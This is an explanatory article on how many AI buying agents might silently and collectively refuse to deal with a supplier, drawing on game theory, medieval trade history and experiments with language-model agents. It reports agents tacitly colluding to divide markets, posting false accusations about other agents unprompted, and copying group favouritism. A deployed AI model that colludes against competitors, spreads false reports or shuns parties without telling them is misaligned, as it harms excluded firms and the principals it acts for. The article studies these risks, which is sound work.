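# Silent collective refusals to deal by AI agents

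## What counts as a silent collective refusal

A silent collective refusal to deal occurs when many AI agents, each acting for a different person or firm, turn away the same party without announcing or explaining it. The party might be a supplier that no buying agent invites to bid, an applicant whom no screening agent passes on to an employer, or a shop that no shopping agent lists. Firms have always turned away some of those who want their business, but a few models can run the agents of thousands of separate buyers, and those agents can refuse a party without any person seeing it. The party can then lose a whole market without learning that anyone excluded it.

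### Agents that choose whom to deal with

An AI agent, in this setting, is an AI system that chooses and acts for a person or firm, called its principal. Most current agents consist of a large language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. A counterparty is any person, firm or other agent with whom the agent might deal.

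Principals cannot spell out everything they want. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares this to the difficulty of writing a contract, which never covers every eventuality. A firm that tells its agent to find reliable valve suppliers has not said what to do about a supplier with no reviews, or one whose website fails to load. The agent decides these cases itself, and a refusal can begin with those decisions.

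Industrial purchasing already works this way at some scale. Keelvar sells software for "sourcing events", rounds in which a buyer asks suppliers for bids. Its founder, Holland (2026), reports in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* that agents operated 90% of the events on its platform over the three months to July 2026, or about 15,000 a month. In small, routine purchases, the agent selects the suppliers, invites them, collects their bids and recommends a winner. Suppliers have begun to use their own agents, which bid in 1,420 events that July. These are a vendor's figures for a single platform, and Romano (2026), in *From Automation to Autonomy*, notes that purchasing staff still decide who gets the contract. Even so, if an agent draws up the list and a person picks from it, the person never considers a supplier the agent left out.

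### Parallel, concerted, silent

A refusal to deal is a decision not to consider, list, answer or trade with a counterparty. The definition is broad because agents can drop a counterparty at any of these stages, and refusals at the early stages leave the least trace.

The line between a silent collective refusal and ordinary competition is blurred, since every purchase passes over some seller. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose repeatedly among eight listings in a mock online store. Some brands of stapler never sold. The agents may have rejected those brands, or they may have ranked another stapler slightly higher every time, but the manufacturer's sales are zero either way. When every agent in the market passes over a product every time, the result is close enough to a refusal that the reasons are worth examining.

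A refusal is parallel if several agents turn away the same counterparty, for whatever reason. A parallel refusal becomes a concerted refusal, or group boycott, when it rests on an agreement or common scheme among those who refuse. What counts as an agreement is a separate legal question. The word "collective" covers both kinds of refusal, so readers can mistake a coincidence for a conspiracy, or sometimes the reverse. The difference matters legally. The US Federal Trade Commission tells businesses that any company may refuse to deal on its own, but that an agreement among competitors to refuse may be an illegal boycott.

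A refusal is silent when those who refuse neither announce nor explain it, so that the target cannot tell it from bad luck. Silence is independent of the other two properties. Strikers who picket a factory, for example, act in concert but openly. In the autumn of 2026 several large retailers were publicly known to be refusing shopping agents in parallel. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) names Amazon among the sites that block them. eBay's user agreement prohibits "buy-for-me agents", and Apetrei's *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta’s Muse* (2026) reports that when the site blocked Meta's agent Muse, Muse told its user. Even so, eBay was not fully open, because it would not say whether it had recently introduced new limits.

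Opinions differ on how silent agents are by nature. Ginzburg (2026), in *If you block an AI agent*, argues that a business gets no signal when agents abandon it, because the lost visits never appear in its figures and the customer never learns that the business was an option. Ginzburg runs a company that builds AI agents, and cites no documented case. Holland maintains that agents send prompt, specific feedback on every bid, whereas losing bidders usually hear nothing from human buyers. This feedback helps suppliers that bid, but a supplier the agent never invited has no bid to get feedback on.

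Principals may be as unaware of a refusal as its targets. In Project Deal, a one-week trial at the AI company Anthropic, agents bought and sold real goods for 69 employees and closed 186 deals. People whose agents ran on weaker models got worse deals and did not notice, according to the summary in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026). The trial concerned the quality of deals, not refusals, but someone who does not notice that their agent got a poor deal is unlikely to notice which sellers it ignored.

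### The valve supplier

In a hypothetical market, twelve competing distributors of industrial parts each use a buying agent, and 5,000 suppliers offer their goods to all twelve. On average, an agent refuses 40% of the suppliers, usually by not answering. One small valve maker writes to all twelve agents, and none replies.

The valve maker can infer very little from one unanswered offer when agents ignore 40% of offers. Twelve unanswered offers would be surprising if the agents decided independently, but working out how surprising takes statistics, and the valve maker doesn't know the 40% rate. Each distributor has only one unremarkable line in a log. The pattern appears only when all twelve logs are read together, and nobody has them all.

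**The supplier once cheated a buyer.** Some years ago it shipped valves that could not take the pressure stated on the label. The buyer's agent recorded this where other agents could read it, and all twelve now avoid the supplier. The refusal is parallel and has a common source, but it is concerted only if the distributors or their agents committed to punishing cheats together. Few people would call it wrongful, because reputations are meant to warn others about bad suppliers, and a supplier that expects to lose business by cheating has a reason not to cheat. The main objections are that the report may be false or the penalty may never end. Any distributor could learn the reason by asking its agent, and the supplier might guess it, knowing what it did.

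Agents can already behave like this in experiments. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes an earlier system, RepuNet, in which language-model agents score one another's reputation from direct encounters and gossip, then use the scores to decide whether to keep a connection.

**The agents saw other agents avoid it.** In this case, nobody knows anything bad about the valve maker. One agent passed it over for a trivial reason, perhaps a late reply, a second agent took that as a warning, and the other ten followed. These refusals depend on one another more closely than in the case of the cheat, but there is still no agreement. It is harder to say whether they are wrongful. In its guidance, the FTC answers a purchasing manager whose supplier always delivers late and who has heard that other companies have dropped it. The manager may recommend a different supplier, as long as the company is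 not part of an agreement with competitors. Without the late deliveries, the manager would have only hearsay, but the FTC's answer would still hold because it rests on a firm's freedom to choose its partners, not on how good its reasons are.

So each distributor can defend its own conduct while the supplier loses twelve customers over one late reply. No one could detect this from a single log, because "other buyers do not use this firm" looks like a reason. Someone would have to put all twelve decisions in chronological order and find that eleven of them contain no new information.

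**All twelve agents run on one model, and it misreads the supplier's web page.** The page shows the valves' safety certificate in a form that the model fails to parse, so every agent concludes that there is no certificate. This can happen without any contact between the agents. It is parallel refusal with no sign of coordination, and it looks more like a product defect than a boycott. If anyone is at fault, it is for carelessness, either by the developer or by distributors that never checked what their agents were discarding. Reid and colleagues point out that one flaw can repeat identically across every agent built to the same specification, which has no equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently. Hadfield and Koh explain that prices can withstand the mistakes of buying agents if each buyer is small in the market and the mistakes are independent and average out to zero.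 Here the mistakes are not independent, because all twelve agents make the same one, and they all affect the same firm.

Twelve buyers could easily end up using agents built on the same model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026, according to the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, *Avis n° 26-A-05*, 2026). However, agents from different developers may not have trouble with the same pages. PPC Land reports that when the authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, the two consulted largely different websites. The authority treats this result as an illustration, not as statistically significant.

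Almost any agent would fail on some pages. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated browsers that openly identified themselves could not read even the home page at 105 of 555 merchants' sites. In a separate check of 330 online stores, only 18 published enough for an agent to work out the full price. The team works for an AI company with a commercial interest in the subject, and a site that deliberately blocks automated visitors differs from a page that a model misreads. Still, the figures suggest that the valve maker could lose all twelve buyers even if they used several models. The developer could discover the fault, and so could anyone who gave the page to the model and asked what it said. The supplier is badly placed to discover it because it has done nothing wrong and the page looks normal to a human reader.

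A new valve maker charges less than a larger rival, which pays distributors a rebate on each of its valves. If one distributor stocked the cheaper valve, the others would have to cut their prices, and all their rebates would shrink. Each distributor's agent is instructed to maximise its principal's profit, and each leaves the new maker out, which protects the rival's margins.

This version is the most likely to be wrongful, and the distinction between parallel and concerted refusal matters most here. An agent might refuse because its own principal earns more on the rival's valves, whatever the other eleven do. But if refusing pays only while the others refuse too, it is fair to ask what keeps them all refusing. The FTC treats boycotts as illegal when they are meant to keep a firm out of a market or to disadvantage an existing competitor, but an investigator would struggle to show that twelve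 programs agreed on anything. The logs may not help, because an agent can give the newcomer a low score without recording that the rebate lowered it. The evidence would be in the payments and in how the agents behave once the payments change.

Laboratory experiments make the behaviour plausible. In simulations where rival firms choose how much to produce, language-model agents with competing profit goals have tacitly colluded and divided a market between them. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), which reviews these experiments, cautions that they often involve only two agents and fixed rules of interaction.

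### Two harder cases

Suppose a thirteenth distributor goes on buying from the valve maker, and the twelve agents respond by refusing to deal with that distributor as well. Ordinarily a shunned supplier needs only one willing buyer to stay in business and show that its valves work. A rule against dealing with anyone who deals with the supplier discourages such buyers by penalising a firm that may have done nothing except disagree. It also looks more like a common scheme than a simple refusal does, since each agent is now policing what others do. But twelve separately written fraud checks could produce the same behaviour if each marks down firms with suspicious trading partners. Such checks are sometimes sensible, because a firm that knowingly buys from a seller of counterfeit safety valves is itself a risk. The thirteenth distributor is at least more likely than the valve maker to notice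 the refusal, because it loses trade it already had.

The other case is a seller that agents decline on ethical grounds, say because its factory uses forced labour. If each of the twelve principals asked for this, they are exercising an ordinary freedom and the agents are following instructions. If none of them asked, and the objection comes from how a developer trained the model, then the developer has closed a market to the seller on its own moral judgement, in the name of twelve companies that never considered the question. Many people would approve of this when the objection is to forced labour, but fewer would if the seller made alcohol or hunting rifles. People who boycott a firm for ethical reasons usually tell it why, because they want it to change. Silence is especially harmful here because a seller that does not know why its orders stopped cannot change its practices or dispute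 the charge.

### What has and has not been observed

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case in which deployed AI agents collectively and silently refused to deal with a counterparty. The news reports from that autumn concern retailers refusing to deal with agents. The French inquiry drew on about 40 contributions from companies and other interested parties. Its published summary, the Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents*, discusses discrimination, control over which offers users see, and algorithmic collusion as risks, and reports no collective refusal.

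That absence is weak evidence, since the target of a silent refusal would not know to report it. Research by Reid and colleagues gives better reason to doubt that concerted refusals are common yet. They consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that organisations seldom build agents to coordinate with one another, and that the agents they expose to outsiders mostly have narrow tasks and strict limits. However, the case of the misread web page requires no coordination.

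Experiments have produced several parts of the process separately. The closest to the valve supplier's situation is a simulated freight market in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), where fifty language-model agents chose among twenty carriers every day for thirty days. Without communicating, they converged on a favourite on the first day, when one carrier drew up to 76% of all requests. The favourite then ran out of capacity and its price rose, so the agents tried cheap newcomers that had no ratings. Within the month, the newcomers' ratings settled close to their true quality. The researchers had reason to expect that unrated carriers would instead stay shut out, since a carrier that nobody chooses never earns a rating.

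How much this should reassure the valve maker depends on its rivals. A lorry fills up quickly, but a large manufacturer may be able to supply all twelve distributors without raising its price, which would leave the agents no reason to look further. Allouah and colleagues' mock store was closer to that case because its prices did not change with the agents' purchases, and some of its staplers never sold.

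## Refusal as punishment: reputation and shunning

The valve maker cheated one distributor with mislabelled valves, and twelve distributors stopped buying from it. Eleven of them have no grievance of their own, and some may be giving up a good price by staying away. Their refusal makes sense mainly as a deterrent. Game theory shows when the threat of losing a whole market is strong enough to deter cheating, and recent experiments show language-model agents carrying out that threat.

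### When honesty pays among strangers

Direct reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. It works when the same two parties keep meeting, because a supplier that cheats a regular customer loses that customer's next order, but it does little for strangers. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent language models consistently refuse to cooperate in dilemmas played only once. Repeating the game increased cooperation, but much less when the partners varied.

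Indirect reciprocity means helping those who have helped others, and refusing those who have not. Researchers usually study it with the donation game, in which one player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. In the version that *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* analyses, players alternate between the two roles and never meet the same partner twice, so nobody can repay a gift directly.

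Suppose everyone gives to players with a clean record and never gives to a player who has once cheated by refusing a gift. A donor who gives pays c now and receives b one round later. Later payoffs count for less, so each round of delay multiplies them by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient players. A player who always gives earns

−c + δb − δ²c + δ³b − … = (δb − c) / (1 − δ²).

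A player who cheats gives nothing now and receives nothing later, so its payoff is zero. Giving is therefore at least as good as cheating when δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b.

With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is one third. A lifetime of giving is worth about 8.9 at δ = 0.9 but about −0.1 at δ = 0.3, so a player that impatient does better to cheat and accept the punishment. For the valve maker, c is roughly the extra cost of making a valve that holds its rated pressure, and b is what the next order is worth. A supplier that plans to close next month has a discount factor near zero, so the threat of a boycott won't keep it honest. A known final round has the same effect on everyone. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so everyone cheats then, which removes the reason to give in the round before, and so on back to the first.

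The calculation also assumes that the next partner knows what the donor did. If only the two parties to a dealing learn of it, the next partner can't tell a cheat from an honest player, so cheating goes unpunished. On this reasoning, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* concludes that self-interested players who observe only their own dealings will all refuse to cooperate. If recipients truthfully tell everyone what the donor did, that is enough to restore cooperation, and the threshold is c/b again, even though nobody else saw the dealing.

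Reports deter cheating less when they reach only some of the players. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) models a population in which each player sees a partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise treats the partner as good. A habitual cheat still receives gifts from partners who don't see its reputation, so honesty is worthwhile only if δ ≥ c/(qb). With c = 1 and b = 3, the threshold is one third if every partner sees the reputation and two thirds if half of them do. If fewer than a third see it, no amount of patience makes honesty worthwhile.

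Even perfect reporting doesn't guarantee cooperation. If everyone refuses everyone regardless of the reports, a player who gives loses c and gets nothing back. Universal refusal is therefore also an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theory shows that shunning can support cooperation, but not that a given group will cooperate.

### How merchants shared the information

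*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sometimes keep its members honest even when each member sees only their own dealings. In a community of fixed size whose members keep meeting at random, a player who has been cheated can start cheating everyone. Each new victim does the same, and the breakdown eventually reaches the original cheat. The fear of setting this off can keep sufficiently patient players honest. This is a bad way to run a market, though, because a single mistake can destroy trust among people who had no part in it. Shared reports avoid this problem by letting the community punish only the cheat.

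Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant who shipped goods abroad had to trust someone there to sell them and send back the money. On Greif's account, the traders hired one another for this work, reported on one another's conduct by letter, and collectively refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. Around 1055, word spread that Abun ben Zedaka of Jerusalem had embezzled a trader's money, and merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with him. They resumed business after he compensated the victim.

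Historians disagree about how typical this was. Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reread the letters and argued that they contain little evidence of collective boycotts, and that the traders also took disputes to court. Greif rejected that reading. It is clear, though, that Ben Zedaka knew the merchants were shunning him and why.

Letters suit a small group whose members know one another. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) proposes a model for larger fairs, based on the law merchant, the commercial law that private judges applied to traders. In the model, a judge keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Traders pay a fee to look up a potential partner, and only those who have done so can later bring a complaint. The judge cannot seize goods, but a trader who loses a case pays the damages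 because an unpaid judgment would drive away future partners. This system needs far less communication than sending letters to everyone, and the accused gets a hearing before anything goes on the record.

### Language-model agents that gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tests whether AI agents can achieve something similar without a judge or a central record of conduct. After each gift or refusal, the recipient posts a message about the donor to a log that all the agents can read. It picks one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes the message in its own words. The message does not have to be truthful. Before deciding whether to give, an agent reads the log and recalls its own past dealings.

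The researchers instructed every agent to care only about its own long-run payoff and did not tell the agents to cooperate. They did tell donors that the messages were permanent and might affect how others treated them, so the agents did not have to discover that reputation mattered.

Each run had nine agents and 36 rounds, with c = 1 and b = 5, so the threshold for δ was 0.2. The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, five times in each condition. The table gives the share of decisions in which donors gave. In the first two columns of results, the agents believed the game would go on indefinitely, and δ was 0.99. The last two columns show conditions in which giving should not be in a donor's interest, even with gossip.

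| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% | 4% |
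| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1% |

Gossip raised cooperation in every model, though the results for Gemini and Qwen3 varied widely between runs. As the last two columns show, DeepSeek in reasoning mode, Qwen3 and o4-mini almost stopped giving when punishment could no longer deter them, so their cooperation looks like a response to the threat of exclusion. GPT-4o Mini gave nearly every time in all three gossip conditions, so that threat is a poor explanation for its behaviour.

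Other models may resemble GPT-4o Mini in this. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models in a game where they could pay into a shared fund to protect the group against a possible catastrophe. Four of the five paid in even when the risk was zero and contributing could only cost them money. Several could identify which choice paid better at a given risk, but their contributions barely changed with the risk. If agents cooperate out of habit, people may credit a system that excludes cheats for honesty that would have existed without it.

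A second experiment in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* is closer to the valve market. Six sellers chose to supply high or low quality, and six buyers chose between a customised product, a cheaper standard one and no purchase. Buyers then posted reviews. With DeepSeek in reasoning mode, sellers supplied high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them, and the share of customised purchases rose from 8% to 95%. GPT-4o Mini's market hardly improved. Buyers earned more on average with reviews in all eight models, which is the best argument for letting agents warn one another about bad suppliers. Sellers earned more in only four. With Kimi-K2, high-quality supply rose from 26% to 99%, but sellers' average earnings fell. Its buyers chose the customised product only 38% of the time, and the price of the standard one was no higher than the cost of supplying high quality.

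The researchers also added agents designed to exploit the others. One greedy agent never gave and never posted. As reports about it accumulated, the other agents gave it less and less, so it lost its income without any collective decision to expel it. In another test, two attackers never gave, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most of the models, the ordinary agents still earned higher average payoffs than the attackers. The researchers found that the more capable agents compared reports and discounted the invented ones. However, the average can stay high even if one slandered agent gets nothing, so this result is weak evidence that any individual is safe from false accusations.

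Mechanisms other than shunning can also produce cooperation. In *CoopEval*, capable models cooperated most when they could make contracts to pay one another depending on the outcome, or hand their decisions to a mediator. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* adds that these mechanisms and reputation differed sharply in practice despite similar theoretical guarantees. A distributor that can claim a refund for a bad valve has less need to join a boycott, though it still has some reason to avoid a supplier that keeps sending bad valves.

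### False reports and exclusion without end

Some of the agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* posted false reports without being told to. In one example, an agent called Jack gave to Kate, an agent running on Qwen3. Kate then announced that Jack had refused, condemned it and advised future agents to withhold help until Jack showed that it would reciprocate. An agent running on Gemini made the opposite mistake and praised a donor that had given nothing.

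A group can absorb many such errors if the victim loses only a single gift each time. The errors do far more damage under the strict rule in the derivation above, which forbids dealing with anyone who has ever been reported. Suppose that each honest party faces a 2% chance per round of a false report. Its chance of a clean record after 50 rounds is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the rule permanently excludes about 64% of honest parties by then. Half are excluded by round 35. Requiring two reports before exclusion reduces the loss over 50 rounds to about 26%, provided the errors are independent.

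Errors may also affect some parties more than others. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to rate people who had helped or refused to help someone. In nearly all the models, ratings varied with the gender and cultural background that people's names suggested. Agents that rely on a record built from such ratings could shun honest firms from one group sooner than equally honest firms from another.

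Forgiveness limits the damage, and in the donation game it need not weaken the deterrent. If a cheat misses one gift and then returns to good standing, cheating saves c now and loses b one round later, after which the cheat is in the same position as an honest player. Cheating is therefore unprofitable when δb ≥ c, the same condition as under permanent exclusion. Permanent exclusion harms a cheat more but deters no additional players.

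That result depends on reliable reporting. With c = 1, b = 3 and δ = 0.9, a player who cheats loses 2.7 in present terms by missing one gift. If other players hear of only one act of cheating in four, the expected loss is about 0.7, less than the 1 that cheating saves, so exclusion has to last longer. Long penalties may therefore be justified where cheating is hard to detect, but they also do more harm when the report is wrong. At a 2% false-report rate, exclusion for five rounds would keep about 9% of honest parties out at any one time.

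The historical and theoretical systems mostly let offenders return. Ben Zedaka paid compensation, a trader at the fairs could pay a judgment, and in another part of Kandori's paper offenders regain their standing after a fixed number of rounds. It is uncertain whether AI agents would forgive as readily. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) cites earlier research that found language models unforgiving after a partner defects. In Chen's simulations, where an agent's own group turned on it, a public reprimand from the rest of the group repaired the breach better than an apology or restitution from those responsible. An excluded supplier can apologize or offer a refund, but a reprimand would have to come from others in the market.

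Silence makes a shared blacklist harder to defend. A threat deters only suppliers that know about it, so a secret blacklist punishes cheats without deterring others. Secrecy also prevents a supplier in Jack's position from disputing the accusation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* itself warns that such systems could be "exploited to unfairly ostracize individuals or amplify biases", and calls for ways to check that shared information is true.

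### Refusing those who deal with the shunned

An agent that turns away a known cheat has refused a partner, just as the cheat did. If others report only that it refused, it gets a bad record for punishing. The proof in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* that gossip can sustain cooperation does not address this problem. In the proof, recipients report only what the donor did, so a donor with a clean record would do better to give to a known cheat and keep that record than to punish the cheat. In the experiments, agents could explain in their messages why a donor had refused. When the researchers replaced these messages with a bare positive or negative signal, several models cooperated less, and cooperation dropped sharply if the agents had no agreed meaning for the signal.

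*Emergence of cooperation* (2026) classifies norms for judging others by how much information they use. First-order norms use only what someone did. Second-order norms also use the reputation of the person they did it to, and third-order norms add the judged party's own reputation and the wider context. Under a second-order norm, an agent can refuse to deal with a cheat without harming its own reputation. Dealing with a cheat can also harm an agent's reputation, and refusals then spread to parties that never cheated anybody.

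Pires and colleagues compared four norms. All four count helping a party in good standing as good and refusing one as bad, but they differ over parties with a bad reputation. One is called "Shunning", in a narrower sense than usual. They simulated each norm in a population of 100 players who copied successful strategies, with b five times c and with occasional errors. The last column shows average cooperation when everyone could see the same reputations.

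| Norm | Helping a party with a bad reputation | Refusing that party | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern-Judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple Standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image Score | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Under Stern-Judging, the thirteenth distributor, which kept buying from the valve maker when the other twelve refused, would get a bad reputation. The twelve would keep their good reputations and could then refuse to deal with the thirteenth as well. Under Simple Standing, all thirteen would remain in good standing, so the valve maker could keep its one customer. Under Shunning, responding to the valve maker's offer damages a distributor's reputation, whether it accepts or refuses. Bad reputations then spread through the market until few parties are left to deal with, which explains the norm's low score.

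Stern-Judging scores high only when everyone agrees on who is bad, so its score supports punishing the thirteenth distributor only in that case. In a second set of simulations, each player kept its own opinions of the others. Cooperation under the norm of Llama 3.3 70B, the model closest to Stern-Judging, fell almost to zero. Suppose one distributor thinks the valve maker is a cheat and refuses to deal with it, while another thinks the valve maker is honest. The second distributor sees an unjustified refusal and lowers its opinion of the first. When the second then refuses to deal with the first, a third firm that still trusts the first objects, and each disagreement leads to more. Agents from different developers have separate memories and different sources, so their situation is closer to this one than to one with a single public record. A rule against dealing with shunned firms could therefore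 do the most harm where agents have the least reason to be confident about who is bad.

Only one of the 21 models, Llama 3.3 70B, had a norm close to Stern-Judging. Most fell between Image Score and Simple Standing, and within most model families the newer and larger versions moved towards Simple Standing. Two models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B, leaned partly towards Shunning. All 21 models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about the agents that firms use now. Prompts also changed the norms, sometimes in unexpected ways. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to imagine itself in the donor's place moved it closer to Shunning.

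Chen's newer experiments, mainly on OpenAI models released up to 2026, are mildly reassuring. When one member of a group disgraced itself, other agents gave less to that member but no less to the rest of its group. However, Chen did not test whether agents would punish a firm for choosing to trade with the offender, which is a closer tie than belonging to the same group.

Agents can also punish others for failing to punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations by Horiguchi and colleagues (2024) in which language-model agents developed this practice. It can keep a boycott from collapsing when members would rather leave the punishing to others. The practice does not always favour honesty. In two of ten runs with agents prompted to be very bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated, and the agents that punished cheats were punished for it. The researchers attribute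 this to the other agents having come to see punishment as a disturbance of the peace.

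## Refusal by copying: group norms and conventions

A supplier that has cheated nobody can still lose every customer if buying agents treat one another's refusals as evidence. Suppose the valve maker is reliable, and each of the twelve distributors' agents forms an impression of it that has a 70% chance of being right. The agents decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier ones chose but not why. The chance that the first two both get a bad impression and refuse is 9% (0.3 × 0.3). The third may have a good impression, but two bad impressions outweigh one good one, so it refuses too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's refusal, so it faces the same choice and also refuses, as does every agent after it. If the agents had ignored one another, the chance of all twelve refusing would have been about one in two million.

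Economists call this an informational cascade. It can happen without ill will, and each agent acts sensibly on what it knows. Whether language-model agents copy in this way depends on which information they respond to. An agent facing an unfamiliar supplier may have several kinds: a label, such as "overseas" or "unlisted", that puts the supplier in a category; how it has seen others treat suppliers in that category; and the supplier's own record in past dealings, which the agent may know first-hand or from gossip.

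### Labels, observed conduct and individual records

Chen built small simulated societies to measure these influences separately. Each had eight agents in two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and a log recorded who gave what to whom. Each agent then made a series of one-off decisions in matched pairs that differed in one respect, such as whether the prompt included the log. Chen measured favouritism as the points an agent gave to the candidate from its own group minus the points it gave to the other. The main tests covered fifteen OpenAI models, and a smaller replication covered three Claude models.

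Group names seemed to have a very strong effect when agents had to give all ten points away. The names alone produced a median of about 6 points of favouritism across the twelve OpenAI models that showed a sizeable effect. The median fell to about 2 when agents could keep points for themselves. The wording of the first version was partly responsible for the difference. Deleting a sentence that told agents they would receive nothing either way cut the share of all-or-nothing splits from over half to a quarter. Chen's explanation is that a choice that doesn't affect a model's own points encourages it to act out its group membership.

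Observed conduct mattered more when agents had to give something up to help others. Adding the log of ten rounds raised favouritism by about 3.5 to 8 points on eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models, beyond the effect of the label. The agents also favoured strangers with their own group's name, although the log recorded nothing about them except their arrival. A valve maker could similarly be harmed by how buyers treat other firms in its category.

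Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones to find out what agents were taking from the log. When everyone in the script had shared equally, favouritism was between 0 and 1.6 points. When the agent's own group had favoured the other side, all eighteen models did too. The agents were therefore copying their group rather than being loyal to it. In another script, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had always been stingy to the agent, and the outsider had been generous. The eleven stronger OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest favoured the insider.

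The table shows results for seven models, in points out of ten. Negative numbers mean the agent favoured the other side. In every column except the first, giving left the agent with less for itself.

| Model | Label alone, giving free | Label alone | Added by real history | Script: own group favours itself | Script: own group favours the other | Script: stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
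| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 8.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 split points almost evenly after real histories. Astra did so in 590 of 592 replies, but its histories contained only equal sharing because it had shared equally from the first round. After a scripted history in which each group favoured itself, Astra and Sonnet favoured their own group by more than 5 points. Opus copied generosity towards the other group but hardly any favouritism towards its own. A market of only agents like Astra might never start excluding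 anyone without cause, but these agents could still join an exclusion that others had started. A developer who tested them only with copies of themselves would not discover this.

The size of these effects depends on wording. Rewriting the prompt as plain prose removed the history effect in GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect persisted in the nine stronger models under all four wordings that Chen tried.

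A good record can thus protect a supplier from a bad pattern, at least with capable agents, but a supplier that nobody buys from has no record. In a related test, agents on eleven of the fifteen models gave about 9 points to an established member of their group and about 1 to a new member.

### Persecution and repair

In Chen's simulations, two named members of a group targeted another member for five rounds while the rest of the group went along with it. On twelve of the fifteen OpenAI models, the victim then gave much less even to members who had not targeted it. Victims mostly kept their points and did not switch to favouring the other group. When Chen added a third group and let agents leave by giving up 3 of their 10 points, at least 92% of victims left on fourteen of the models.

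Time alone did not undo the damage. On GPT-5.6 Terra, after fifteen uneventful rounds, the victim's favouritism towards its own group was 2.3 points if nobody had made amends, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after restitution and 9.3 after a public reprimand from the rest of the group. Chen sees the reprimand's effect as further evidence of conformity, because a reprimand shows the agent what the group now stands for. Even after a reprimand, victims on the stronger models still gave the perpetrators almost nothing.

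A single purchase from another buyer might not be enough to help an excluded supplier. In another of Chen's scripts, a group member won a prize and shared it with the whole group, but agents treated the rest of that group no better afterwards. Chen concludes that agents learn a norm from repeated behaviour, not from one act. The comparison is limited because Chen's victims knew who had wronged them and could see the reprimand, while buyers in a silent exclusion may not know there is anything to reprimand.

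### How conventions form and tip

Chen's scripts gave agents a pattern to copy, but other experiments show how a pattern can arise among agents that start without one. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had both members of each pair choose a letter from the same list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and their prompts did not mention a wider population. On three of the four models tested, the whole population still settled on one letter within about 15 rounds.

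Some letters became the convention more often than expected by chance, even when individual agents had no preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 70B with no memory chose M 51% of the time. The split was still about even after one encounter, but after two, agents chose M 56% of the time. This happened because the order in which agents had played the letters affected how they responded to mismatches. An agent that had mismatched by playing M and then Q chose M next 85% of the time, while one that had mismatched by playing Q and then M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Later partners therefore met M more often, and it grew into the convention.

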